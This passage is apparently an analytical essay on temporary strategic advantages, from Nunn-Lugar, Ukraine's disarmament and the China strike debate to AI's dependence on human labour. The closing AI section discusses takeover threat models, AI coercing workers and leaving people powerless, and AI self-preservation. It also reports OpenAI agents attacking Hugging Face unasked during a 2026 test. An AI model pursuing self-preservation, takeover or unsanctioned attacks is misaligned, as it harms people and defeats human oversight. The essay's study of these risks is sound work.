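| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |

Contractors destroyed the missiles, silos and submarines, but a "deactivated" warhead had only been removed from its missile or bomber. Russia dismantled warheads itself, without American observers, and could have kept some in storage.

By 2012 Congress had authorised $8.8 billion for the Pentagon's part of the work, about the price of four B-2 bombers, including their development costs. With the Energy and State Departments' shares, the total was over $13 billion. The Pentagon's part comes to about $1.2 million for each of the 7,616 warheads, but this overstates the cost per warhead because much of the money went to other work. In 2004, for example, nearly 45% of the Pentagon's request was for a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons.

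The tally also includes weapons that Russia would have retired anyway. The START I treaty of July 1991 already required large cuts, and many of the missiles were old, so in Russia the programme mainly made the cuts faster and safer. William Perry, the US defence secretary from 1994 to 1997, said that no weapon system had produced as much American security per dollar. He was not a neutral judge, but the programme cost only roughly a tenth of one percent of the defence budget, so it did not need to achieve much to be worth the money.

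### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

The programme made more difference outside Russia. Belarus had 81 single-warhead missiles and Kazakhstan had about 1,400 long-range warheads. Ukraine had about 1,900, more than Britain, France and China combined. None of the three could launch these weapons, because Moscow kept the codes. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the American secretary of state that Russia was considering disabling the missiles by swapping a small component during routine maintenance.

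That May the three countries signed the Lisbon Protocol, promising to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan did so with little dispute, but Ukraine first wanted compensation and protection against Russia. In January 1993 Ivan Selin, the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described how understandable moves could produce a crisis. Ukraine would hold out for assurances, and Russian politicians would speak up for ethnic Russians in Crimea, which would alarm Ukrainians and make them more reluctant to disarm.

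The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine reached a deal in January 1994. Within ten months Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, and Russia would send it 100 tonnes of reactor fuel. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the fuel and promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the deal used small, matching steps, so either side could stop if the other did. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

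Ukraine's advantage was also temporary. Vitalii Kataev, whose papers later showed how inaccurate Soviet missiles had been, advised in September 1994 that warheads became dangerous after about 12 years, and some of those in Ukraine were close to that age. He suggested that Russia stop asking for them, because Ukraine would soon ask Russia to take them and have to pay for the transfer. Kataev had an interest in a cheap settlement, but Ukraine had no plant that could rebuild warheads, so its bargaining position would probably have been worse a few years later.

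### Buying the uranium

Kazakhstan also had more than half a tonne of weapons-grade uranium, left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project, at a factory in Ust-Kamenogorsk. This was enough for more than 20 bombs, by the usual rule of thumb of 25 kg each. Kazakhstan's government told the Americans about it in 1993. In October 1994 an American team arrived and spent several weeks packing the uranium into steel drums. Military transport aircraft flew it to the United States in late November, and it ended up at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The operation, called Project Sapphire, cost the United States tens of millions of dollars, including compensation to Kazakhstan.

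The much larger purchase was from Russia. In February 1993 the two governments agreed that the United States would buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian weapons over twenty years, diluted for use in power stations. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most reactors need only 4 or 5%. Suppose a plant mixes 1 kg of weapons uranium with 28.5 kg of uranium at 1.5%. The uranium-235 content is then

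(1 × 0.90 + 28.5 × 0.015) / 29.5 = 0.045

or 4.5%. At this rate 500 tonnes makes about 14,750 tonnes of fuel material, close to the roughly 14,450 that Russia delivered. By 2007 the plants had diluted 285 tonnes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2007), and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. Officials described the total as 20,000 warheads, a figure they got by dividing 500 tonnes by 25 kg.

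Power companies paid for most of the uranium purchase when they bought the fuel, so it did not depend on Congress voting money each year. Russia earned about $17 billion and kept its enrichment plants busy. Price disputes interrupted deliveries in the late 1990s, after the United States had privatised the company that bought the uranium. American power stations came to rely on Russian supplies, which Congress banned in 2024 with exemptions until 2028.

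The uranium purchase is the hardest to undo of everything the United States did with its lead over Russia. Russia would have to enrich the material again, and most of it has already been used in American reactors. But Russia kept several hundred tonnes of other weapons uranium, far more than its present arsenal needs.

### What Russia would not open

Russia and the United States often disagreed about access. American engineers wanted to see the buildings for which they were designing alarm systems, but the Russian defence ministry did not want them inside. The Pentagon bought 123 km of fencing for warhead storage sites. The ministry said it would put up the fencing itself, but reportedly little of it went up. An agreement in 2003 gave Americans some access to these sites.

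That year GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that Russia had not paid its agreed $275 million share of a storage site for nuclear material at Mayak. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) described two other projects that had wasted almost $200 million. One was a plant to dispose of rocket fuel, which never operated because Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites. These failures suggest that Russian officials treated some of the aid as free money, though the sums were small compared with the cost of the whole programme.

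Efforts to dismantle the biological weapons programme were the least successful. The Soviet Union had kept a huge programme after promising in 1972 to have none, as Yeltsin admitted in 1992. That year he agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military site, and later military ones. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories. In Kazakhstan, where the new government had no reason to protect the secret, Americans helped to tear down a factory built to produce anthrax by the tonne.

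In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement governing the Pentagon's work, and cooperation nearly stopped after the agreement expired the following June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The United States had been able to buy access only while Russia needed the money, and Russia was no longer poor. Its economy had grown from about $200 billion in 1999 to over $2 trillion, and its leaders disliked being treated as a charity case. At the end of 2014 Russia also turned down most further American help with protecting its nuclear material.

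### The dispute over NATO and economic aid

Few people now argue that Nunn-Lugar was a mistake, but they disagree much more about whether the United States made good use of its wider lead over Russia.

One group of critics blames NATO enlargement. George Kennan wrote in 1997 that enlargement would be the most fateful American error since the Cold War, because it would inflame Russian nationalism and make arms control harder. Perry later wrote that he had considered resigning over the timing of enlargement. Many Russians also feel that the West deceived them. In February 1990, during talks on German unification, Secretary of State James Baker told Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" east. The treaty signed that September restricted foreign troops and nuclear weapons only in the former East Germany, so Moscow had no binding promise about other countries.

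Defenders of NATO enlargement point out that the new members asked to join. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic entered in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including the three Baltic states that had been part of the Soviet Union. Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine, but no NATO member. Defenders argue that the United States used its temporary advantage well, because admitting the Baltic states would have been far more dangerous once Russia had recovered. Enlargement is also a good example of Ikenberry's lock-in. But we can't tell from which countries were attacked whether the defenders are right, since Russia might never have attacked Poland anyway, and enlargement may have caused some of the hostility it protects against.

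There is little evidence in the weapons programmes that NATO enlargement ruined cooperation. Work on missiles and submarines in Russia continued for more than a decade after the first new members joined, and the uranium kept arriving until 2013. The visits to biological sites had broken down before NATO invited any new members. START II, the 1993 treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, is a better example for critics of enlargement. The Russian parliament delayed it until 2000, partly because of NATO, but also because of the American bombing of Iraq and Serbia and the cost of replacing Russia's largest missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

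Other critics think the West gave Russia too little economic help. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who advised both Poland and Russia, recalls that Western governments gave Poland a $1 billion fund to stabilise its currency and later cancelled about half of its official debt, but refused to do the same for Russia in 1992. Richard Nixon called the aid that year "pathetically inadequate". Russian output fell by about 40% in the 1990s, which discredited the reformers and their Western supporters. The usual reply is that any larger sum would have been wasted because of corruption and a central bank that kept printing money. In July 1998 the IMF paid out $4.8 billion to support the rouble, and Russia defaulted within weeks.

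The Marshall Plan seems to have worked mainly by helping politicians who already wanted reform. Reformers ran Russia's government for most of 1992, so the case for generous aid then is fairly strong. The case for the later loans is much weaker, because the reformers had lost most of their influence by then.

American policy served Ukraine worst. In April 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, but it set no date and offered no protection in the meantime. The declaration gave Moscow a grievance without giving Ukraine any means of deterring an attack, and people on both sides of the enlargement debate have criticised it.

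### The Budapest Memorandum

Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest on 5 December 1994 in return for Ukraine joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight, as in NATO, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that normally means "guarantees".

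Russia broke the memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again, far more violently, when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine called for consultations in March 2014, the Russian foreign minister refused to take part. Russian officials have falsely claimed that Russia promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Britain and the United States met the memorandum's literal terms. They later went well beyond those terms by imposing sanctions on Russia and sending weapons to Ukraine, but too late to prevent either attack.

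This was an unusually clear case of the commitment problem, because Russia had made its promise while it was weak. Russia and Ukraine could exchange reactor fuel for warheads in instalments, but Ukraine needed protection indefinitely, and after June 1996 it had no warheads left to withhold.

Removing Ukraine's weapons still looks defensible, even though the memorandum failed to give Ukrainians what they most wanted from it. Some people conclude that Ukraine should have kept the weapons, as the political scientist John Mearsheimer recommended in 1993. It had a missile industry and might eventually have replaced the launch codes. But the warheads were ageing, and Ukraine would have had to build new ones while nearly bankrupt, without Western aid and possibly under sanctions. Russia would have seen the work and had a strong motive to attack before it was finished. Ukraine could perhaps have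 held out for a stronger promise, but Washington was not offering one.

### Arms control after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, until it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). He later offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did too. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired. Russia's foreign ministry then said neither side was bound any longer, according to a report relayed by Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026).

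For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and a 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches remain in force. The 1991 withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons were never binding.

The Trump administration wants any new treaty to include China, which has more than 600 warheads and has so far refused to negotiate limits. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps to limit arsenals. Xi's own statement, though, left out China's usual demand that the United States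 and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control with them.

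## Why governments use or waste temporary advantages

The missiles that the United States paid Russia to destroy stayed destroyed after Russia recovered, but Russia's promises to Ukraine did not survive the recovery. The other leads described so far had similarly mixed results:

| Advantage | How long it lasted | Did its holder recognise it? | What the holder tried | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
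| American atomic monopoly | 4 years | yes, but expected it to last longer | vague threats, and an offer to give it up | no agreement and no clear Soviet concession |
| Hydrogen bomb | 3 years | yes | building it first | nothing, since both sides then had it |
| MIRVs | about 5 years | yes | deploying them first | nothing, and the larger Soviet missiles gained more |
| Spy satellites | under 2 years | yes | photographing without permission | freedom to photograph any country from orbit |
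| Khrushchev's missile lead | never existed | he knew it was false | pressure over Berlin | a larger American missile force |
| Ultra | about 5 years | yes | secret use in battle | a share in the Allied victory |
| Secret knowledge of ciphers | 2 to 15 years for particular methods | partly | a short-key standard, rigged machines, export limits | much of the access, but no monopoly |
| American economic dominance | decades | yes | aid and institutions | the IMF veto and NATO |
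| American power over post-Soviet Russia | about 20 years | yes | paying to destroy weapons, enlarging NATO | fewer weapons, a larger NATO |

The last column is partly a matter of judgement, since satellites might have become free to fly over other countries without any American effort. Even so, the table counts against two simple explanations. The length of a lead is a poor guide to its results, because the shortest real lead in the table produced a rule that still holds, while the atomic monopoly produced no agreement. Recognising a lead isn't enough to make good use of it either, since nearly every holder knew it was ahead.

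### Do leaders act on the windows they see?

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied historical cases in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) and found that leaders often don't use a temporary advantage. In 1905, for example, Germany could have fought France when France had little prospect of help from allies, because its ally Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany kept the peace, then went to war nine years later on worse terms.

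Van Evera's count of nine major wars that arguably arose from windows seems to contradict Lebow's finding. The clearest modern case is probably Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941, while an American embargo was draining Japan's oil reserves. But both findings can be right, because Lebow asks how often windows lead to war, while Van Evera asks how often wars come from windows. Suppose, using invented numbers for everything except Van Evera's nine wars, that there were 60 serious windows, nine of which led to war, and 600 comparable periods without a window, 15 of which led to war. Leaders would have let 85% of the windows pass, yet a window would still have made war six times as likely. Real numbers would be hard to get, since leaders see many windows that do not exist.

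In a 1987 article on declining power, Jack Levy treats prevention as one motive for war among several. This motive is stronger when a state expects to fall far behind, thinks a later war is likely and is confident of winning now. A government can therefore have this motive and still have better reasons to wait. Levy's account is more careful than the claim that temporary advantages cause wars, but harder to test, because other motives can explain away almost any result.

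David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) also considers how far ahead leaders look. Confronting a rising state requires sacrifices now, while the danger from it is distant and uncertain, so leaders concerned with the next few years often prefer to cooperate with it. The rising state, which expects to be stronger later, has good reason to seem harmless. This would explain why established powers so often help their future rivals to grow. The argument can become circular, because historians may infer from a leader's failure to act that he was focused on the short term, and then use that focus to explain the failure.

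Governments also have options short of war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a major war. Frank von Hippel nevertheless wrote in American Scientist in 2010 that a preventive strike on a nuclear programme, whether Soviet, Chinese, North Korean or Iranian, would start one. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

### The debate on attacking China's nuclear programme

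The United States considered a preventive strike on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. It was in a much stronger position than it had been against the Soviet Union in the 1940s, because it had thousands of nuclear weapons, China had none, and Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese programme. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), Burr and Richelson use declassified papers to show that the US government did more than discuss the idea.

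President Kennedy told the National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban was to halt or delay China's bomb. He expected China to be America's chief antagonist from the late 1960s. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China accept a ban. The options ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called open force unrealistic because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether China surrendered quickly or the war widened.

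Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May. Dobrynin refused to discuss it and complained about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions. Kennedy wondered about trading the fleet away. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

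In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban, and told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a China with nuclear weapons would become "more restrained", and he could hardly plot with Washington against another communist country while trying to lead the communist movement.

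American planning continued without him. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. The Joint Chiefs were also studying an air attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, they reported on 14 December, three weeks after Kennedy's assassination, that bombing was feasible, but recommended considering nuclear weapons for it.

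### What a strike would have gained

The first detailed civilian study of an attack on China's nuclear facilities came in April 1964, more than a year after Kennedy first raised the idea. Its author was Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff. *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* concluded that an attack would put the known plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years. China would then rebuild them, probably underground and with better air defences, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. It also could not be sure that it had found every site.

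The study found that a Chinese bomb did not justify "great political costs or high military risks". With the bomb, China could threaten its neighbours, but the United States could destroy China in return, so Chinese leaders would probably be cautious. Washington was already telling Asian governments that the bomb would matter little, which would be hard to reconcile with going to war over it.

Robert Johnson preferred to wait for major Chinese aggression, which would make a strike easier to justify. But China was unlikely to provide that excuse. Once it had tested a bomb, other countries would increasingly accept it as a nuclear power, and it might also have hidden weapons. In military terms, the best time to attack was therefore before the test, when the political case for attacking was weakest.

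At a planners' lunch on 17 September, Henry Rowen of the Defense Department argued for attacking China's nuclear plants. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff described the argument in a memorandum to Bundy the next day. Rowen thought his colleagues were looking only a few years ahead. The Soviet Union had first tested a bomb 15 years earlier, and its power had grown enormously since. In another 15 years China might have crude ICBMs, and fear of them might push the United States into a $30 billion missile defence. India could probably build a bomb within a year. A limited air attack without nuclear weapons could destroy the two main Chinese plants and gain two to five years, which Rowen thought well worth having.

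The others answered that China was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1949, and that countries such as Israel had their own reasons to want a bomb. An American strike might also encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear sites. Rowen conceded that he had combined the best case for an attack with the worst case for Chinese behaviour.

China first flew an ICBM over its full range in 1980, so he was nearly right about the missiles. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. But Robert Johnson was right about the more important question of how China would behave. It fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it did not use its bomb to coerce its neighbours.

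### Why Washington dropped the idea

By the time Rowen spoke, President Lyndon Johnson had made his decision. On 15 September Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone had agreed that a Chinese test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack. They left open the possibility of striking if war with China began for other reasons, and of acting jointly with Moscow. Johnson approved their position the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

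In August, American analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before 1965, because they expected it to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The supposed reactor was actually a uranium processing plant. The bomb used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was unfinished but which had produced weapons-grade material in January. A commando raid on Baotou, probably the most practicable covert attack, would therefore have been too late to stop the test. Bombing both plants would have done more damage, but the complex that made the bomb's nuclear core was at Jiuquan, which was not on Robert Johnson's list.

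Lyndon Johnson was running for election as a man of peace against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and Burr and Richelson think this made him less inclined to attack China's nuclear facilities. The election was probably not decisive, because he still did not attack after his landslide win in November. An attack would have been harder to justify by then, but officials were still arguing for one. In December, George Rathjens of the US arms control agency complained in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the April study had undervalued the effect a strike might have on other countries' nuclear plans. Johnson's wish to avoid war with China, which also limited his bombing of North Vietnam, better explains his restraint. The risk was hard to defend without Soviet support and when a strike would delay China's nuclear program by only a few years.

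### Bad estimates and unclear aims

A government can wait too long if it misjudges how long its lead will last. American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb seem to have had this effect. The explanation fits the Chinese case poorly. According to McCone's notes of the lunch on 15 September, Rusk said that knowing the exact date of China's test would not help him, because he knew of nothing he would do about it. Bad estimates seem to explain why governments prepare late better than why they decide not to act.

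A government may also waste a lead because it never decides what to use the lead for. In 1963 some American officials wanted China to sign a treaty, while others wanted to destroy its nuclear plants. Chiang Ching-kuo hoped to bring down its government. Kennedy called a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone had given him a full analysis of its likely effects, and he probably never saw the one Robert Johnson finished that year.

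But a clear aim didn't help with the hydrogen bomb. Truman knew exactly what he wanted and got it, yet the lead was short. The institutions founded after 1945 have lasted, although nobody designed them as a whole. A clear aim probably matters most when the window is short and a mistake is hard to correct, as it would have been with an attack on China.

### Rival agencies, voters and scruples

The United States lost some opportunities because its agencies disagreed. In 1963 the State Department defended the NATO fleet that Kennedy was willing to trade, although it is doubtful that Khrushchev would have agreed to the trade. Secrecy made the disputes worse. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA's covert operations, said at the lunch on 17 September that he had raised the idea of attacking China several times at the White House and been told to "keep his mouth shut".

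Agencies quarrel over successful policies too, so rivalry alone cannot explain failure. On China they eventually reached a broad consensus against attacking. Rivalry can even correct mistakes. In 1964 Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, insisted that a Chinese nuclear test was imminent, and two outside physicists told the CIA it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium.

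Domestic politics and moral limits are harder to separate. Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democracies do not fight preventive wars. Levy and Joseph Gochal offered Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as a counterexample, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a stronger one. Voters can also make it risky for a government to give up a lead, as with the hydrogen bomb.

The China papers contain little moral argument. Robert Johnson ruled out a bare "power play" at the start because he thought it would do too much political damage, and he worried that critics would call the United States warlike or racist. Scruples may have mattered little, or officials may just find it easier to write about other people's objections than about their own. Either way, governments that care about foreign opinion will behave somewhat as if they had scruples, unless they can act in secret.

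### Why the weak distrust the strong

A leading state that wants to bargain has to convince the other side that it will punish refusal and that it will not punish agreement. Greater strength makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) reviews the evidence for this view. Before 2003, Saddam Hussein had little reason to think that cooperating fully with inspectors would save him from an American attack. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme soon after the invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 rebels with NATO support overthrew and killed him. When an American official proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Kim Jong Un had an obvious reason to refuse.

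Debs nevertheless doubts that this distrust causes wars. In his model, if the weak state gives way now, the strong one can raise its demands later. The weak state foresees this and asks for more at the start. Suppose it would settle for 3 in each of two years. If it expects to get only 2 in the second year, it asks for 4 in the first, and the total is the same (ignoring any preference for getting things sooner). The distrust changes when the weak state receives its share, but not the chance of war.

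Debs finds a different danger in unequal power. The strong state may gamble on a quick victory because winning would spare it from making any future concessions. The weak state may fight on, hoping its opponent will tire.

His argument is convincing for disputes over money or territory that the two sides can divide, but it seems weaker for disarmament. The weak state in his model keeps its weapons after making a deal, whereas Gaddafi had to give up a possible means of defending himself. An early payment is little use to a ruler who expects the deal to leave him open to attack. Nor do all weak states distrust strong ones. Kazakhstan, which had no quarrel with the United States and wanted its help, willingly gave up its weapons-grade uranium.

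### Gains that depend on the weaker side

Much of what a leading country might want from its advantage requires other countries' agreement. The United States could build a hydrogen bomb alone, but it could not inspect Soviet mines or keep countries in the IMF without their consent. The gains that lasted were often those the weaker side wanted or came to want, such as satellite photography and the sale of Russian uranium. An attack on China would only have delayed its bomb, because China would still have wanted one afterwards.

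A rival's consent is not always necessary. Ultra helped to defeat Germany without it, and NATO took in new members against Russia's wishes. A rival that consents while weak may also change its mind once it recovers, as Russia did with Ukraine. The explanation can also become circular if the only evidence that a rival accepted an arrangement is that the arrangement survived. To avoid this, one would have to ask at the time of the deal whether the weaker side would still want it after recovering. In 1994 Russia had a clear financial reason to keep selling uranium, but much less reason to respect Ukraine's borders once it was strong again.

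### How far to trust the comparison

The table has only nine cases, so almost any of the six explanations can be made to fit. The cases also influenced one another. The failure of the Baruch Plan made officials wary of a hydrogen bomb ban, and the Bay of Pigs made Kennedy wary of commandos. Some of the same people were involved in several cases. Paul Nitze argued against postponing the hydrogen bomb test, asked for the 1963 study of how to coerce China and later warned of the window of vulnerability. Several cases are also episodes in the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, so together the nine offer less independent evidence than cases from nine separate countries would.

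Most of the leads studied here were American, partly because the United States has opened more of its records than Russia or China. Its officials' doubts and quarrels are therefore easier to find than those of their opponents, which may make the American government look unusually confused. The cases are also famous, and a lead is more likely to become famous if it produced a crisis or a quarrel about a lost opportunity. Governments may have used many smaller leads quietly and well, or missed them without noticing.

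Even the well-documented cases have gaps in the record. In September 1963 McCone and Chiang Ching-kuo agreed to set up a joint group to plan raids on China's nuclear sites, but Burr and Richelson could find no details of what it did.

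## The period in which AI depends on human labour

In the cases so far, one government had a lead over another. Some writers on AI safety think that people in general now have a lead over AI systems. Those systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and eventual replacement, and people run the power plants, work the mines, staff the chip factories and repair what breaks. A hostile AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. An AI whose goals required it to keep running would have to wait until machines could do all this work, which would give people some time to make AI safe.

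People would also have leverage over AI systems, because they could grant or withhold something the systems need. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, suggests that people could bargain by offering physical work, and might deliberately delay AI's independence to keep this advantage. He also warns that if AI systems have reason to preserve themselves, such a delay could turn their relations with people into conflict.

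The argument offers no protection against an AI that does not care whether it survives. Yamakawa thinks advanced systems may come to value survival because it helps with other goals. But in July 2026, during a security test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. An agent that ends its own run gives up little if others carry on, so this is weak evidence of what AI would do if all AI systems might stop running.

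### What self-sufficiency would require

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone than artificial general intelligence, a term people use for very different things. To reach it, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves without any people.

To do without human labour, AI systems would first have to keep themselves running. With today's hardware, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and replace parts as they wore out. For a while the systems could make room for more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more hardware, so robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. Over longer periods the systems would have to find new materials and sources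 of energy, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what people know.

If people were still maintaining the power plants when they died, an AI that knew how to do the job might not build the robots it needed in time. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do a job and actually doing it to be short, because AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years.

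Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and ways for machines to communicate. He asked several language models to rate the difficulty of each, on a scale from problems that engineers could solve within a few years to ones that might take over a century. He concludes that full independence could take more than a century at the current level of technology, but much less with human help. The list is more useful than the ratings, since language models have no special ability to predict how long unsolved engineering problems will take.

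### Five years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will be self-sufficient within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* sets out their reasons.

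Lee's main doubts are about robot bodies. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, while robots can dance more easily than they can pick something up without crushing it. Durability is also a problem, since a person can work for decades but a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair within days. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots seemed to work well on a university campus six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

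Cotra thinks the robots' "brains" are the bigger obstacle, as they were for self-driving cars. If so, Waymo's slow progress with those cars, which Lee also cites, partly supports Cotra, because better AI would remove the obstacle. The Starship example supports Lee more clearly.

She asked Lee whether, once robot bodies were good enough, it would be right to extrapolate from production that doubled every year. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, about the current rate by her account, doubling would give 10 million robots in total after ten years and a billion after about 17. But if each robot lasted only a week, keeping 10 million at work would take 520 million new ones a year, several times the number of cars the world builds. Production would not reach that rate until the seventeenth year. Durability could therefore matter as much as production growth, which is Lee's point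 about repair.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because chip production can't keep up with demand and automating it would be profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning an unfamiliar job from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee is less sure that automation would be profitable, since most routine work in a chip factory is probably automated already.

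Cotra told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform every human expert at computer-based work in the early 2030s, and that with people's physical help it might then need only a year or two to take over its own production. In her forecast, AI might use robots, and might also direct people in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee does not rule out such machines, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

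Neither forecast is based on much measurement. The record of comparable products supports Lee's forecast better than Cotra's, but those products came before AI systems could do much of the engineering. Both would revise their forecasts depending on how much robots improve in the next few years. Lee would look mainly at how many humanoid robots companies make and what they cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole AI production chain and record which tasks people still do.

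### Takeover before self-sufficiency

AI's need for human workers could shrink a great deal before it disappeared. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She asked Lee about a time when it might need only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them. Lee thinks AI might be able to run a society this way a decade or more before it became fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. He also thinks it would need far more than a thousand workers, because the jobs are scattered. If a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that a robot can't.

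Cotra thinks it matters how many people an AI would need, because one that needed only hundreds or thousands might find enough volunteers or coerce enough people. Human leverage would therefore become weak long before AI could do without people.

Cotra also warns that AI might take over the world and keep control while still needing people for essential physical tasks. It would then have a reason to keep some people alive, but those people might no longer be able to decide anything important. AI's dependence on human labour is therefore a much better reason to doubt early extinction than to doubt an early loss of control. She says developers should not wait until AI is self-sufficient to introduce safeguards.

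The end of the period may not be obvious either. Cotra expects a time when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. Forecasters of the first Soviet bomb had a specific event to look for, a nuclear test.

### What people would do with the time

One use of this period is to study how AI goes wrong. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to improve alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend).

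Another use is to build ways of monitoring what companies do. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, as banking supervisors sometimes do. They could then check whether a company was keeping its promises, which outsiders cannot easily do.

Governments could also make further automation conditional on safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the framework for American law that Amodei proposed on 30 November. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities.

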